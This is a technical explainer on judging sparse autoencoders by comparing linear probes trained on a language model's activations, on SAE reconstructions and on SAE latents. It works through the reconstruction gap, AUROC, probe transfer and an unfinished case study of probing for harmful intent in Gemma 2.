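# Evaluating sparse autoencoders with probes: comparing reconstructed activations and latents with the model's own activations

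## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and the lack of known true features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, train SAEs on language models hoping that each direction will represent something a person can recognise, such as French text or a question mark. It is hard to check whether an SAE achieves this because nobody knows beforehand what the right directions are. One partial check uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property people have labelled, such as harmful intent in a user's request. A researcher trains one probe on the model's own internal state and another on the SAE's version of it, then compares how well they detect the property.

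### Activations and the SAE equations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation, written $x$. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small model in which this vector had 512 entries, one per artificial neuron. Trying to interpret such a vector by finding what each neuron responds to mostly fails. For example, one neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

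The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. This can work as long as only a few properties are present at once. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an activation as a mixture of a few features, out of perhaps millions or billions that the model can detect. If this is right, it should be possible to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a good dictionary.

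An SAE computes that sum in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Each entry of the resulting vector $z$ is a latent. The decoder has one direction $d_i$ per latent (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). It scales each direction by its latent's value, then adds the scaled directions and a bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If only latents 7 and 40 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, then $\hat{x} = 2d_7 + 0.5d_{40} + b_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction error is $e = x - \hat{x}$.

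Width and L0 describe most SAEs. Width is the number of latents in the dictionary, and L0 is the average number active on one token. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, with widths from 16 thousand to 1 million and L0 values from 10 to 150. In the widest of these, fewer than one latent in 6,000 is active on a token on average.

Training typically minimises a loss with two terms, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda S(z)$, where $S$ penalises having many or large active latents and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The terms conflict because, at a fixed width, using more latents per token can improve reconstruction but gives a person more to interpret. New designs usually claim a better trade-off between the two, but this alone doesn't show that their latents are informative. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024),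 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent. Such an SAE would amount to a lookup table, and nobody would learn anything from it.

The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs, the early kind, zero out negative values and penalise the sum of the latents' values, which has the side effect of shrinking latents that ought to be large.
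- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents on each token and zero the rest, so the researcher sets L0 directly.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent; values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged.
- BatchTopK SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced, keep the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so one token can use more than $k$ latents and another fewer.
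- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries together, and the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones.

Given enough latents, an SAE can activate fewer of them at a time by dropping a general "punctuation" latent and keeping separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, since each mark then activates one latent instead of two. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train on the sum of the reconstruction losses of all the nested dictionaries. This forces the early latents to stay general but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

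### Features, concepts and latents

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a direction that an SAE has learned and for whatever the model itself represents. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to avoid the confusion. Here, a feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any SAE has found it. A latent is one unit of an SAE's dictionary. A concept is a property that people have labelled in a dataset.

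A latent can fail to match a feature. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent in a 300-latent SAE that fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" because a separate latent fired on that name instead. Only the SAE had changed, so the model presumably still treated Lily as a female name.

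A labelled concept may also not match a single feature in the model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. A concept as loose as harmful intent may not correspond to any single feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggest that the classifier that detects harmful intent in their own experiments may be relying on a mixture of many other things. They also doubt whether a canonical set of "true concepts" exists inside a model. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. So when no latent matches a labelled concept, the problem may lie with either the SAE or the label.

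### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe gives each vector a score, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ so that labelled positive examples get high probabilities and negative ones get low probabilities. The probe uses only one direction, so if it succeeds, the concept can be read along that direction in activation space. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labels. It can also be trained on $\hat{x}$ or $z$, and a k-sparse probe is restricted to $k$ selected latents.

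Researchers score a probe on examples it was not trained on. A test set from the same source as the training data shows whether the probe has memorised its examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, which comes from a different source, can also show whether the probe relies on a pattern specific to the training data. Smith and colleagues found such a pattern in an early version of their dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, where all the questions were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions. A probe could have learned that a question mark means "harmless", passed any test drawn from the same data and then failed elsewhere. They cleaned the formatting to fix this. Their final data had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 OOD examples. The OOD examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick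 a model into complying) that were not in the training set.

The usual score for such a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three harmful prompts get probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The probe correctly orders five of the six pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

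AUROC depends only on the order in which the scores rank the prompts. With a cut-off of 0.5 the probe classifies three of the five prompts correctly, and with 0.3 it classifies four correctly, but its AUROC is 0.83 either way. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing probes whose scores have different scales. It also means that a probe can have a perfect AUROC and still need a new cut-off before anyone can use it.

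### Reading the latents

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't evaluate an SAE by matching its latents to those features and counting the misses. Chanin says this is why benchmarking SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training, similar to the test loss used elsewhere, but reported finding nothing satisfactory. Researchers can avoid the problem by using artificial activations built from features they choose, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) do in *SynthSAEBench*, but they still have no such list for a real language model.

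People can judge latents by reading the text they fire on, but only for a small share of the latents in a large SAE. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) showed five raters the text on which a latent fired and asked whether the latent seemed to have one meaning ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). They collected 405 ratings over 81 SAEs, five per SAE, and each SAE had about 131,000 latents. The three designs they compared received similar ratings, which is unsurprising with so few ratings per SAE. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. At a minute per latent, one person would need about thirty years without a break to check them all.

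Automatic labelling replaces the raters with a language model. The model is first given passages on which a latent fires, and it writes a short description of what they share. Then it (or a second model) uses the description to predict where, or how strongly, the latent fires on a set of passages. The latent's score is the accuracy of those predictions or their correlation with the real values. With this method, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could score 1,000 latents in each of 154 SAEs. As a baseline they scored an SAE with random weights, which did much worse than the trained ones but still had an average clearly above zero.

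A poor description can get a high score. Gao and colleagues cite an example from earlier work on neurons, in which a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "fires on the word stop" scored well because it covered every case where the unit fired, and the score gave little weight to the other occurrences of "stop", where the unit did not fire.

Averaging over latents adds a different problem, which Smith and colleagues illustrate with an extreme SAE. Let the activation have $N$ entries and the dictionary $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $N$. Suppose $M-N$ of the latents each fire on one specific word pair, and the remaining $N$ together represent the whole activation. Most of the latents are then easy to describe, but the $N$ that represent the activation are as opaque as the neurons were.

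The plain average over latents can be very misleading. Suppose there are $M = 100{,}000$ word-pair latents that each score 0.9 and $N = 1{,}000$ other latents that each score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. If a typical token activates one word-pair latent and all 1,000 of the others, weighting each latent by how often it fires gives an average of about 0.10. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted average alongside the plain one.

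An SAE this extreme would be easy to spot because its L0 would be about 1,000, but milder cases are harder to detect. In the SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, fewer than 0.06% of latents (under 80 of 131,000) fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be less interpretable. They barely affect an unweighted average score, despite firing so often. Weighting latents by how often they fire fixes this, but not the larger problem that labelling grades only the latents an SAE has and so misses any feature the SAE didn't learn.

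### Reconstruction error and next-token loss

Measures of the reconstruction do take account of what is missing. Mean squared error is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ over many tokens. Since its size depends on the scale of the activations, researchers usually divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$, and subtract the result from one to get explained variance:

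$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations while recovering almost none of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activations with 100 entries, each a sparse combination of 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right target L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered them nearly perfectly in one of the two versions of the data, so recovery was possible in that version. With 32 features per dimension, the artificial data was severely crowded, and features may be easier to recover in real models.

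The other standard measure asks what the error does to the model's behaviour. A language model's next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Researchers run the model once as normal and once with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and report the rise in loss. Some convert the rise into a "loss recovered" score, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) define in *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE evaluations, as

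$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. The catch is in $H_0$. Wiping out an activation wrecks the model, and next to a wreck almost any reconstruction looks good. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this kind of measure. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

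All of these figures average over everything in the activation, so they may barely change when a single concept is lost. Suppose a concept lies along one direction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance. An SAE that erased this direction and kept everything else would still explain 99.9% of the variance. Next-token loss has a similar weakness. If the concept matters for one token in a thousand, and erasing it raises the loss on that token by one unit, the average loss rises by only 0.001. The increase would be even smaller for a concept that the model represents but rarely needs to predict the next token.

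So an SAE's explained variance and its effect on the loss don't show whether it has kept information about a particular concept, such as harmful intent. A probe is at least trained to detect that concept, and the drop in its score from $x$ to $\hat{x}$, called the reconstruction gap, is specific to that concept.

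## Comparing probes on original and reconstructed activations: definition and calculation

The comparison uses one labelled dataset, one SAE and two probes. Both probes need to be trained and evaluated in the same way, because any difference between them other than their input activations will look like damage done by the SAE.

### The procedure

1. Choose a concept and collect labelled texts. The label should have a definition that settles the odd cases. Smith and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model went on to refuse. They counted a request for the number of words in a harmful text as harmless.

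2. Choose a layer that has an SAE, and a token position. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, probed 113 datasets at the last token, so that everything relevant would already have appeared in the text. They used layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B because probes on $x$ did best there. Smith and colleagues used the same layer of the chat version of that model. They got comparable results from the token that closes the user's message and from taking the maximum over all tokens. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes a third option, averaging over all the tokens in the text.

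3. Run the model on every text and save $x$. Then run the SAE on each $x$ and save $\hat{x}$, along with $z$ if the latents are of interest.

4. Divide the texts into training, validation and test sets once, and use that division for both probes.

5. Fit a logistic regression to each kind of vector, searching the same range of regularisation strengths. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights that makes it harder for a probe to memorise its training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten strengths, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over ten orders of magnitude, and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation examples. With more than 128 training examples they set aside 20% for validation. With fewer they used cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data in each round.

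6. Score both probes on test data from the same source and then on OOD data. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested it on another language. The test scores shouldn't guide any earlier choice: a researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will make SAEs look better than they are.

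7. Repeat with different random seeds, both for the probe and for the SAE where more than one is available. The *FaithfulSAE* experiments averaged probe accuracy over SAEs trained from different seeds.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares probes on the latents of two SAEs over eight tasks and finds accuracy differences of at most 0.3 percentage points, about as much as a probe's accuracy varied between seeds. A reconstruction gap of that size from a single run would be weak evidence of a real difference. Because both probes are tested on the same examples, a researcher can also estimate a range for the gap by resampling those examples many times and recomputing both scores each time. This range reflects only the variation due to which test examples were chosen, so it doesn't replace repeating the experiment with another SAE.

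### The reconstruction gap

Write $S(x)$ for the test score of the probe on $x$ and $S(\hat{x})$ for the test score of the probe on $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction gap is

$$G = S(x) - S(\hat{x})$$

*Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text*, an informal blog post, reports results for logistic regressions trained to distinguish scientific abstracts written by people from those written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The inputs were activations from GPT-2 Small, a much smaller, older model, averaged over the first 49 tokens of each abstract. On 2,000 held-out abstracts, AUROC was 0.978 with $x$ and 0.975 with $\hat{x}$, so $G = 0.003$.

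The same gap can mean different things for different concepts. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 leaves a good classifier, while a drop from 0.60 to 0.55 removes half of what little the probe had learned. Dividing by the distance from chance makes the two comparable:

$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S(x) - S(\hat{x})}{S(x) - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

For AUROC, $S_{\text{chance}}$ is 0.5. For accuracy, it is the share of the larger class, because a probe could get that score by giving every example that class's label. The normalised gap is 11% for the drop from 0.95 and 50% for the drop from 0.60. In the GPT-2 experiment, it is $0.003/0.478$, or 0.6%. The normalised gap is useless when the probe on $x$ barely works. If $S(x)$ is 0.52 and chance is 0.5, a random change of 0.01 is half the signal.

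Near an AUROC of 1.0 both versions of the gap make large changes look small. Suppose AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.989. The gap is 0.010 and the normalised gap is 2%, but the share of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order has gone from 0.1% to 1.1%. The error ratio captures this:

$$R = \frac{1 - S(\hat{x})}{1 - S(x)}$$

Here $R$ is 11. A drop from 0.75 to 0.74 has the same gap but gives an $R$ of 1.04. In the GPT-2 experiment, $R$ is $0.025/0.022$, about 1.14.

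This case is common because probes on $x$ often do very well. Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful intent had an AUROC of 1.0 on validation data and about 0.999 OOD. With a baseline this high, the gap between the two scores looks small unless the SAE has done severe damage. The error ratio instead exaggerates tiny differences, because its denominator may come from only a few misordered pairs, or be zero if the probe on $x$ is perfect. It makes sense to report the ratio with the two scores and the size of the test set.

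### Transferred and retrained probes

A probe for $\hat{x}$ can be either retrained or transferred. A retrained probe is fitted to $\hat{x}$ from scratch. A transferred probe is the one already fitted to $x$, applied to $\hat{x}$ with the same weights and bias. A good score for the retrained probe means that some direction in $\hat{x}$ separates the classes. The transferred probe scores well only if the original direction still separates them. When the score is accuracy, the original threshold must also still work. Smith and colleagues, *FaithfulSAE* and the GPT-2 experiments all used retrained probes.

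When a researcher replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ inside the model, the later layers keep the weights they learned on $x$, as a transferred probe does. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a refitted classifier's success doesn't imply that a frozen network will process the reconstruction as it processed the original. Retrained probes are better for testing whether a concept can still be read from $\hat{x}$ at all, while transferred probes come closer to testing whether something trained on $x$ can still read it.

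For a transferred probe the effect of the SAE is easy to work out. Since $\hat{x} = x - e$,

$$w\cdot\hat{x} + b = (w\cdot x + b) - w\cdot e$$

The score changes by exactly $w \cdot e$, so the part of the error at right angles to $w$ has no effect, however large it is. There is no reason to expect errors to point in random directions, because an SAE that cannot represent a concept will make errors along that concept's direction every time the concept appears. If the directions were random in a 512-dimensional activation space, $w \cdot e$ would typically be only about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 4%, of the product of the lengths of $w$ and $e$.

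The equation also explains when AUROC falls. Take a positive example $p$ and a negative example $n$ that the probe on $x$ puts in the right order by a margin of $m = w \cdot x_p - w \cdot x_n$. After reconstruction the order flips only if

$$w\cdot e_p - w\cdot e_n > m$$

An error that shifts every score by the same amount never satisfies this. It can still ruin accuracy by pushing scores across the cut-off.

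The sparsity penalty in ReLU SAEs tends to cause shrinkage, which has a similar effect. Suppose the component of $x$ along the concept direction is 1 in positive examples and 0 in negative ones, with equal numbers of each, and the probe's cut-off is 0.5. If the SAE reconstructs only 0.4 of the component, $w \cdot e$ is 0.6 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones.

| Probe | Negative examples | Positive examples | Cut-off | Accuracy | AUROC |
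|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On $x$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Transferred to $\hat{x}$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Retrained on $\hat{x}$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% | 1.0 |

The transferred probe classifies every example as negative, so it is right half the time. The positives still score higher than the negatives, so a lower cut-off would correct the errors. A researcher who reported only transferred accuracy would conclude that the SAE had destroyed the concept, when it had only scaled it down.

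Real errors are messier than this. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the SAE's error into a part that is a linear function of $x$ and a nonlinear remainder. The split helps to show what retraining can repair. Write the error as $e = Ax + r$, where $A$ is a matrix and $r$ is the remainder, so that $\hat{x} = (I - A)x - r$. If there are weights $w'$ with $(I-A)^{\top}w' = w$, then

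$$w'\cdot\hat{x} = w\cdot x - w'\cdot r$$

A retrained probe with these weights undoes the linear part of the error. In the shrinkage example, $w'$ is $2.5w$, which scales 0.4 back up to 1. If $I-A$ removes the concept direction, no such weights exist, so retraining can't recover it.

The larger weights also multiply the remainder $r$. Suppose the SAE also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 along the concept direction. Without shrinkage, AUROC would be 0.9998. With the positives at 0.4 instead of 1, it falls to 0.92, and retraining a probe on that direction can't raise it. Shrinkage alone doesn't lower AUROC, but it makes other errors lower it much more.

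This also affects step 5, because regularisation usually penalises the sum of squared weights, and weights 2.5 times as large incur 6.25 times the penalty. If both probes used the same regularisation strength, the one on $\hat{x}$ might score worse simply because its inputs were smaller. The same range of strengths should therefore be tried for both probes, and the best value for each selected using its own validation scores. Rescaling the inputs beforehand, as was typically done in the GPT-2 experiment, also helps.

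### Explained variance can point the other way

Losing a low-variance concept barely lowers explained variance, and an SAE can also keep a concept intact while explaining almost none of the variance. Suppose the activations have two orthogonal components. One is a nuisance component, unrelated to the concept, with a variance of 100. The other is the concept, which is $+1$ in half the examples and $-1$ in the rest, so its variance is 1. The total variance is 101.

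If the SAE keeps the nuisance and drops the concept, its explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{1}{101} \approx 99\%$$

and every probe on $\hat{x}$ is at chance, because nothing in $\hat{x}$ depends on the concept. If it keeps the concept and drops the nuisance, its explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{100}{101} \approx 1\%$$

and there is no gap at all. A perfect probe on $x$ has its weights along the concept direction, so the error $e$ is at right angles to $w$ and $w \cdot e$ is 0 on every example. In the other case $w \cdot e$ equals the entire signal.

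Training pushes SAEs towards the first of these outcomes. If an SAE could represent only one of the two directions, choosing the nuisance would reduce its squared error by 100, while choosing the concept would reduce it by 1. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same problem, which is that squared error allocates an SAE's capacity according to distances in activation space.

Real models have something like the nuisance direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies models in which some tokens have enormous activations along the direction of greatest variance. When the researchers removed this direction before training an SAE and put it back afterwards, the SAE reconstructed the rest of the activation more accurately, including on ordinary tokens. The removed direction amounted to an extra coefficient on top of the SAE's usual 64. When they reduced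 the 64 to 63 to compensate, between 68% and 80% of the improvement remained in three models and over 99% in a fourth. So the dominant direction had been using capacity that the SAE could have used elsewhere, although these figures are for reconstruction and not for probes.

An SAE can explain less variance than another and still be more useful. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs on what remains of each layer's activation after removing a linearly predictable part. These SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs, but when the activations at several layers were replaced at once, they preserved the model's next-token predictions better.

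### Can a probe on the reconstruction beat one on the original?

In one sense $\hat{x}$ can't contain anything that $x$ lacks, because the SAE computes $\hat{x}$ from $x$ alone. Write the SAE as a function, $\hat{x} = f(x)$, and let $g$ be any classifier of $\hat{x}$. Then $g(f(x))$ is a classifier of $x$ that gives exactly the same answers. The best possible classifier of $x$ is therefore at least as good as the best possible classifier of $\hat{x}$. In information theory this is the data processing inequality,

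$$I(\hat{x}; y) \le I(x; y)$$

where $y$ is the label and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

With linear probes, the gap can be negative for reasons other than noise. Even if $g$ is linear, $g(f(x))$ usually isn't linear in $x$, because which latents the encoder sets to zero depends on the input. A linear probe on $\hat{x}$ can therefore draw a boundary that no linear probe on $x$ could.

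Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that fits this situation better. They choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted classifiers and measure how well the best of them predicts the label:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x) = \inf_{h \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log h(y \mid x)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x)$$

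$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the same loss for classifiers that get no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every classifier, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, processing can increase $I_{\mathcal{V}}$. In their example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can use none of it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes the information usable.

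An SAE can do something similar by removing noise. Suppose an activation $x$ has 100 entries, each with independent random noise of standard deviation 0.1. When the concept is present, one entry, chosen at random, also has 1 added to it. The entries are interchangeable, so the best logistic probe on $x$ adds them all up. The sum is 1 higher on average for positive examples, but its noise also has a standard deviation of 1, so AUROC is only about 0.76.

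The SAE in this case has one JumpReLU latent per entry, with a threshold of 0.5. Noise almost never reaches 0.5, and an entry that is on almost never falls below it, so the reconstruction is almost always zero everywhere except at the entry that is on. The entries of $\hat{x}$ then sum to 0 for negatives and about 1 for positives, which gives an AUROC of almost exactly 1.0 and a gap of $-0.24$. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, this SAE explains only about a third of the variance in $x$, because most of that variance is noise.

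*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model's own predictions. With 56 or more active latents, replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowered the next-token loss, and the "loss recovered" score reached 1.03. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this, so the result is probably unusual, and it needs replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that $\hat{x}$ lost nothing, because $\hat{x}$ can lose some information while making other information easier to read, and the two effects might cancel. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) propose measuring what one representation adds when a classifier already has access to another. They used this to study what deeper layers of a language model add to simple word embeddings. Here a researcher could fit one probe to $\hat{x}$ alone and another to $x$ and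 $\hat{x}$ side by side. If the second does better, $x$ contains linearly usable information that $\hat{x}$ doesn't provide, even if the ordinary gap is zero.

The data processing inequality applies to a single position, or to the whole sequence of activations, but not to averages or maxima taken over tokens after the SAE has run. The average of $\hat{x}$ over a text is a function of all the activations in that text, but not of their average. Suppose one text has activations $1$ and $-1$, and another has two activations of $0$. The average of $x$ is 0 for both texts, so no classifier could use it to separate them. If the SAE reconstructs $1$ as 1 and both $0$ and $-1$ as 0, the average of $\hat{x}$ is 0.5 for the first text and 0 for the second.

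### Every linear probe on the reconstruction is also a probe on the latents

The decoder is linear, so substituting its equation into a probe on $\hat{x}$ gives

$$w\cdot\hat{x} + b = w\cdot(W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}) + b = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}w)\cdot z + (w\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b)$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on $z$. The weight on latent $i$ is $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how far that latent's decoder direction points along the probe's direction. If only latents 7 and 40 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, the score is $2(w \cdot d_7) + 0.5(w \cdot d_{40})$ plus a constant. A linear probe on $z$ with access to every latent can therefore reproduce the scores of any linear probe on $\hat{x}$.

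Most linear probes on $z$ can't be rewritten as linear probes on $\hat{x}$, because their weights don't have the form $W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}w$. In the GPT-2 experiment, $\hat{x}$ had 768 entries and $z$ had 24,576, so a probe on $z$ had 32 times as many weights. Without regularisation, the best linear probe on $z$ must fit the training data at least as well as the best one on $\hat{x}$. It may not do better on the test set, though, because the extra weights also make it easier to memorise the training examples.

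A linear probe on an SAE's latents can outperform one on its reconstruction even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose the activation $x$ is $-1$, 0 or 1, and the concept is "$x$ isn't zero". The SAE has two ReLU latents, $z_1 = \max(x, 0)$ and $z_2 = \max(-x, 0)$, with decoder directions $+1$ and $-1$, so its reconstruction $\hat{x} = z_1 - z_2$ equals $x$. A linear probe on $x$ or $\hat{x}$ always gives 0 a score between those of $-1$ and 1, so its AUROC is 0.5 if $-1$ and 1 are equally common. But $z_1 + z_2$ is 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative, so a linear probe on the latents can separate them perfectly. The reconstruction gap is zero here and doesn't measure how useful the latents are.

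*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that, in superposition, a label that depends linearly on the features can depend nonlinearly on the activation. Recovering the sparse features first, which is a nonlinear operation, can make the label linear in the probe's inputs again. This requires the recovery to work, and the paper is largely about SAEs failing to recover features that appear in new combinations.

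The equation applies to a probe with access to all the latents. Its guarantee doesn't extend to a k-sparse probe, which uses only $k$ of them, because $w \cdot d_i$ is generally nonzero for nearly every latent. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that in a linear autoencoder, replacing the decoder $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, leaves every reconstruction unchanged, since $WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$. A probe on all the latents can adjust its weights to account for the rotation, but a concept that one latent represented may now be split between several.

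The equation also depends on how the researcher combines tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) writes a probe's score as $\theta^{\top}\text{Agg}(A)$, where $A$ holds the activations at every token and $\text{Agg}$ turns them into a single vector. If $\text{Agg}$ picks one token or takes the average, it commutes with the decoder, so the equation still holds. Taking the maximum does not commute with the decoder. For example, suppose two latents have decoder directions $+1$ and $-1$, and latent 1 has the value 1 on one token while latent 2 has the value 1 on the next. The reconstructions are 1 and $-1$, and their maximum is 1. Taking the maximum of each latent first gives 1 and 1, which decode to 0.

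### Do SAE probes learn only a subset of what linear probes can?

In a comment on Smith and colleagues' post, one reader argued that their experiment was unfair to SAEs. The reader said that the latents contain strictly less information than the activations because reconstruction is imperfect. The reader added that latents are "basically linear", so an SAE probe can learn only a subset of the functions available to a linear probe on $x$. If this were right, the SAE probe could never fit the training data better than the linear probe, and could outperform it only by generalising better from a smaller set of functions.

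Latents can't contain more information than the activation at the same position, but they may contain just as much even when the reconstruction is imperfect. In the shrinkage example, the SAE returns only 0.4 of the concept component. This is a large error, but dividing by 0.4 recovers the original component exactly.

Everything except $\sigma$ is "basically linear". The pre-activations are the values $W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$, before the encoder applies $\sigma$. A linear probe on these with weights $u$ is equivalent to a linear probe on $x$ with weights $W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}u$, so "basically linear" is correct for pre-activations at a single token. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes probes on pre-activations as well as on latents, on the grounds that a TopK function with only 64 active latents sets nearly all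 values to zero and so destroys some information. The same function also lets a probe on the latents do things that a linear probe on $x$ cannot.

The claim also holds for a probe that uses a single ReLU or JumpReLU latent at one token. The latent never decreases as $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ increases, where $w_i$ is its row of the encoder matrix. Any cut-off on the latent therefore divides the examples exactly as some cut-off on $w_i \cdot x$ would, and a linear probe on $x$ could also use the direction $w_i$.

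The claim fails with two latents. The probe $z_1 + z_2$ computes the absolute value of $x$, which no linear probe on $x$ can do. Probes on latents also can't reproduce every linear probe on $x$, because they can't read a direction that the SAE drops entirely. Which kind of probe does better on a given concept therefore has to be tested by experiment.

In the GPT-2 experiment, the probe on the latents $z$ did best, with an accuracy of 94.4% and an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 92.4% and 0.978 for the probe on the original activations $x$ and 91.8% and 0.975 for the probe on the reconstructions $\hat{x}$. All three probes used the same kind of classifier and the same texts, and the latents did slightly better at every layer except the first few. This alone wouldn't refute the reader's argument, because a smaller set of functions can generalise better than a larger one. But the author also averaged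 over tokens after running the SAE, so the averaged latents could contain information about a text that the averaged activations had lost.

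## What experiments with reconstruction probes have found

Smith and colleagues' study of harmful intent is the most informative experiment on reconstruction probes so far, because it measured the gap on two kinds of data. The gap was close to zero on prompts similar to the probe's training data, but more than ten times larger on prompts from other sources. The other experiments mostly tested on data like the training data, and several probed latents or the reconstruction error instead of comparing $x$ with $\hat{x}$.

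### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

The 2025 study used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a Google model. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether probes on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary linear probes. The reconstruction probe was a side experiment that they didn't expect to be useful in practice, but it could show whether the SAE had preserved the relevant information.

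The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A probe might separate these by alarming words alone, so the researchers added harder cases. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks. They made others harmless by keeping the wording but changing the task, for example by asking the model to count the words in the request.

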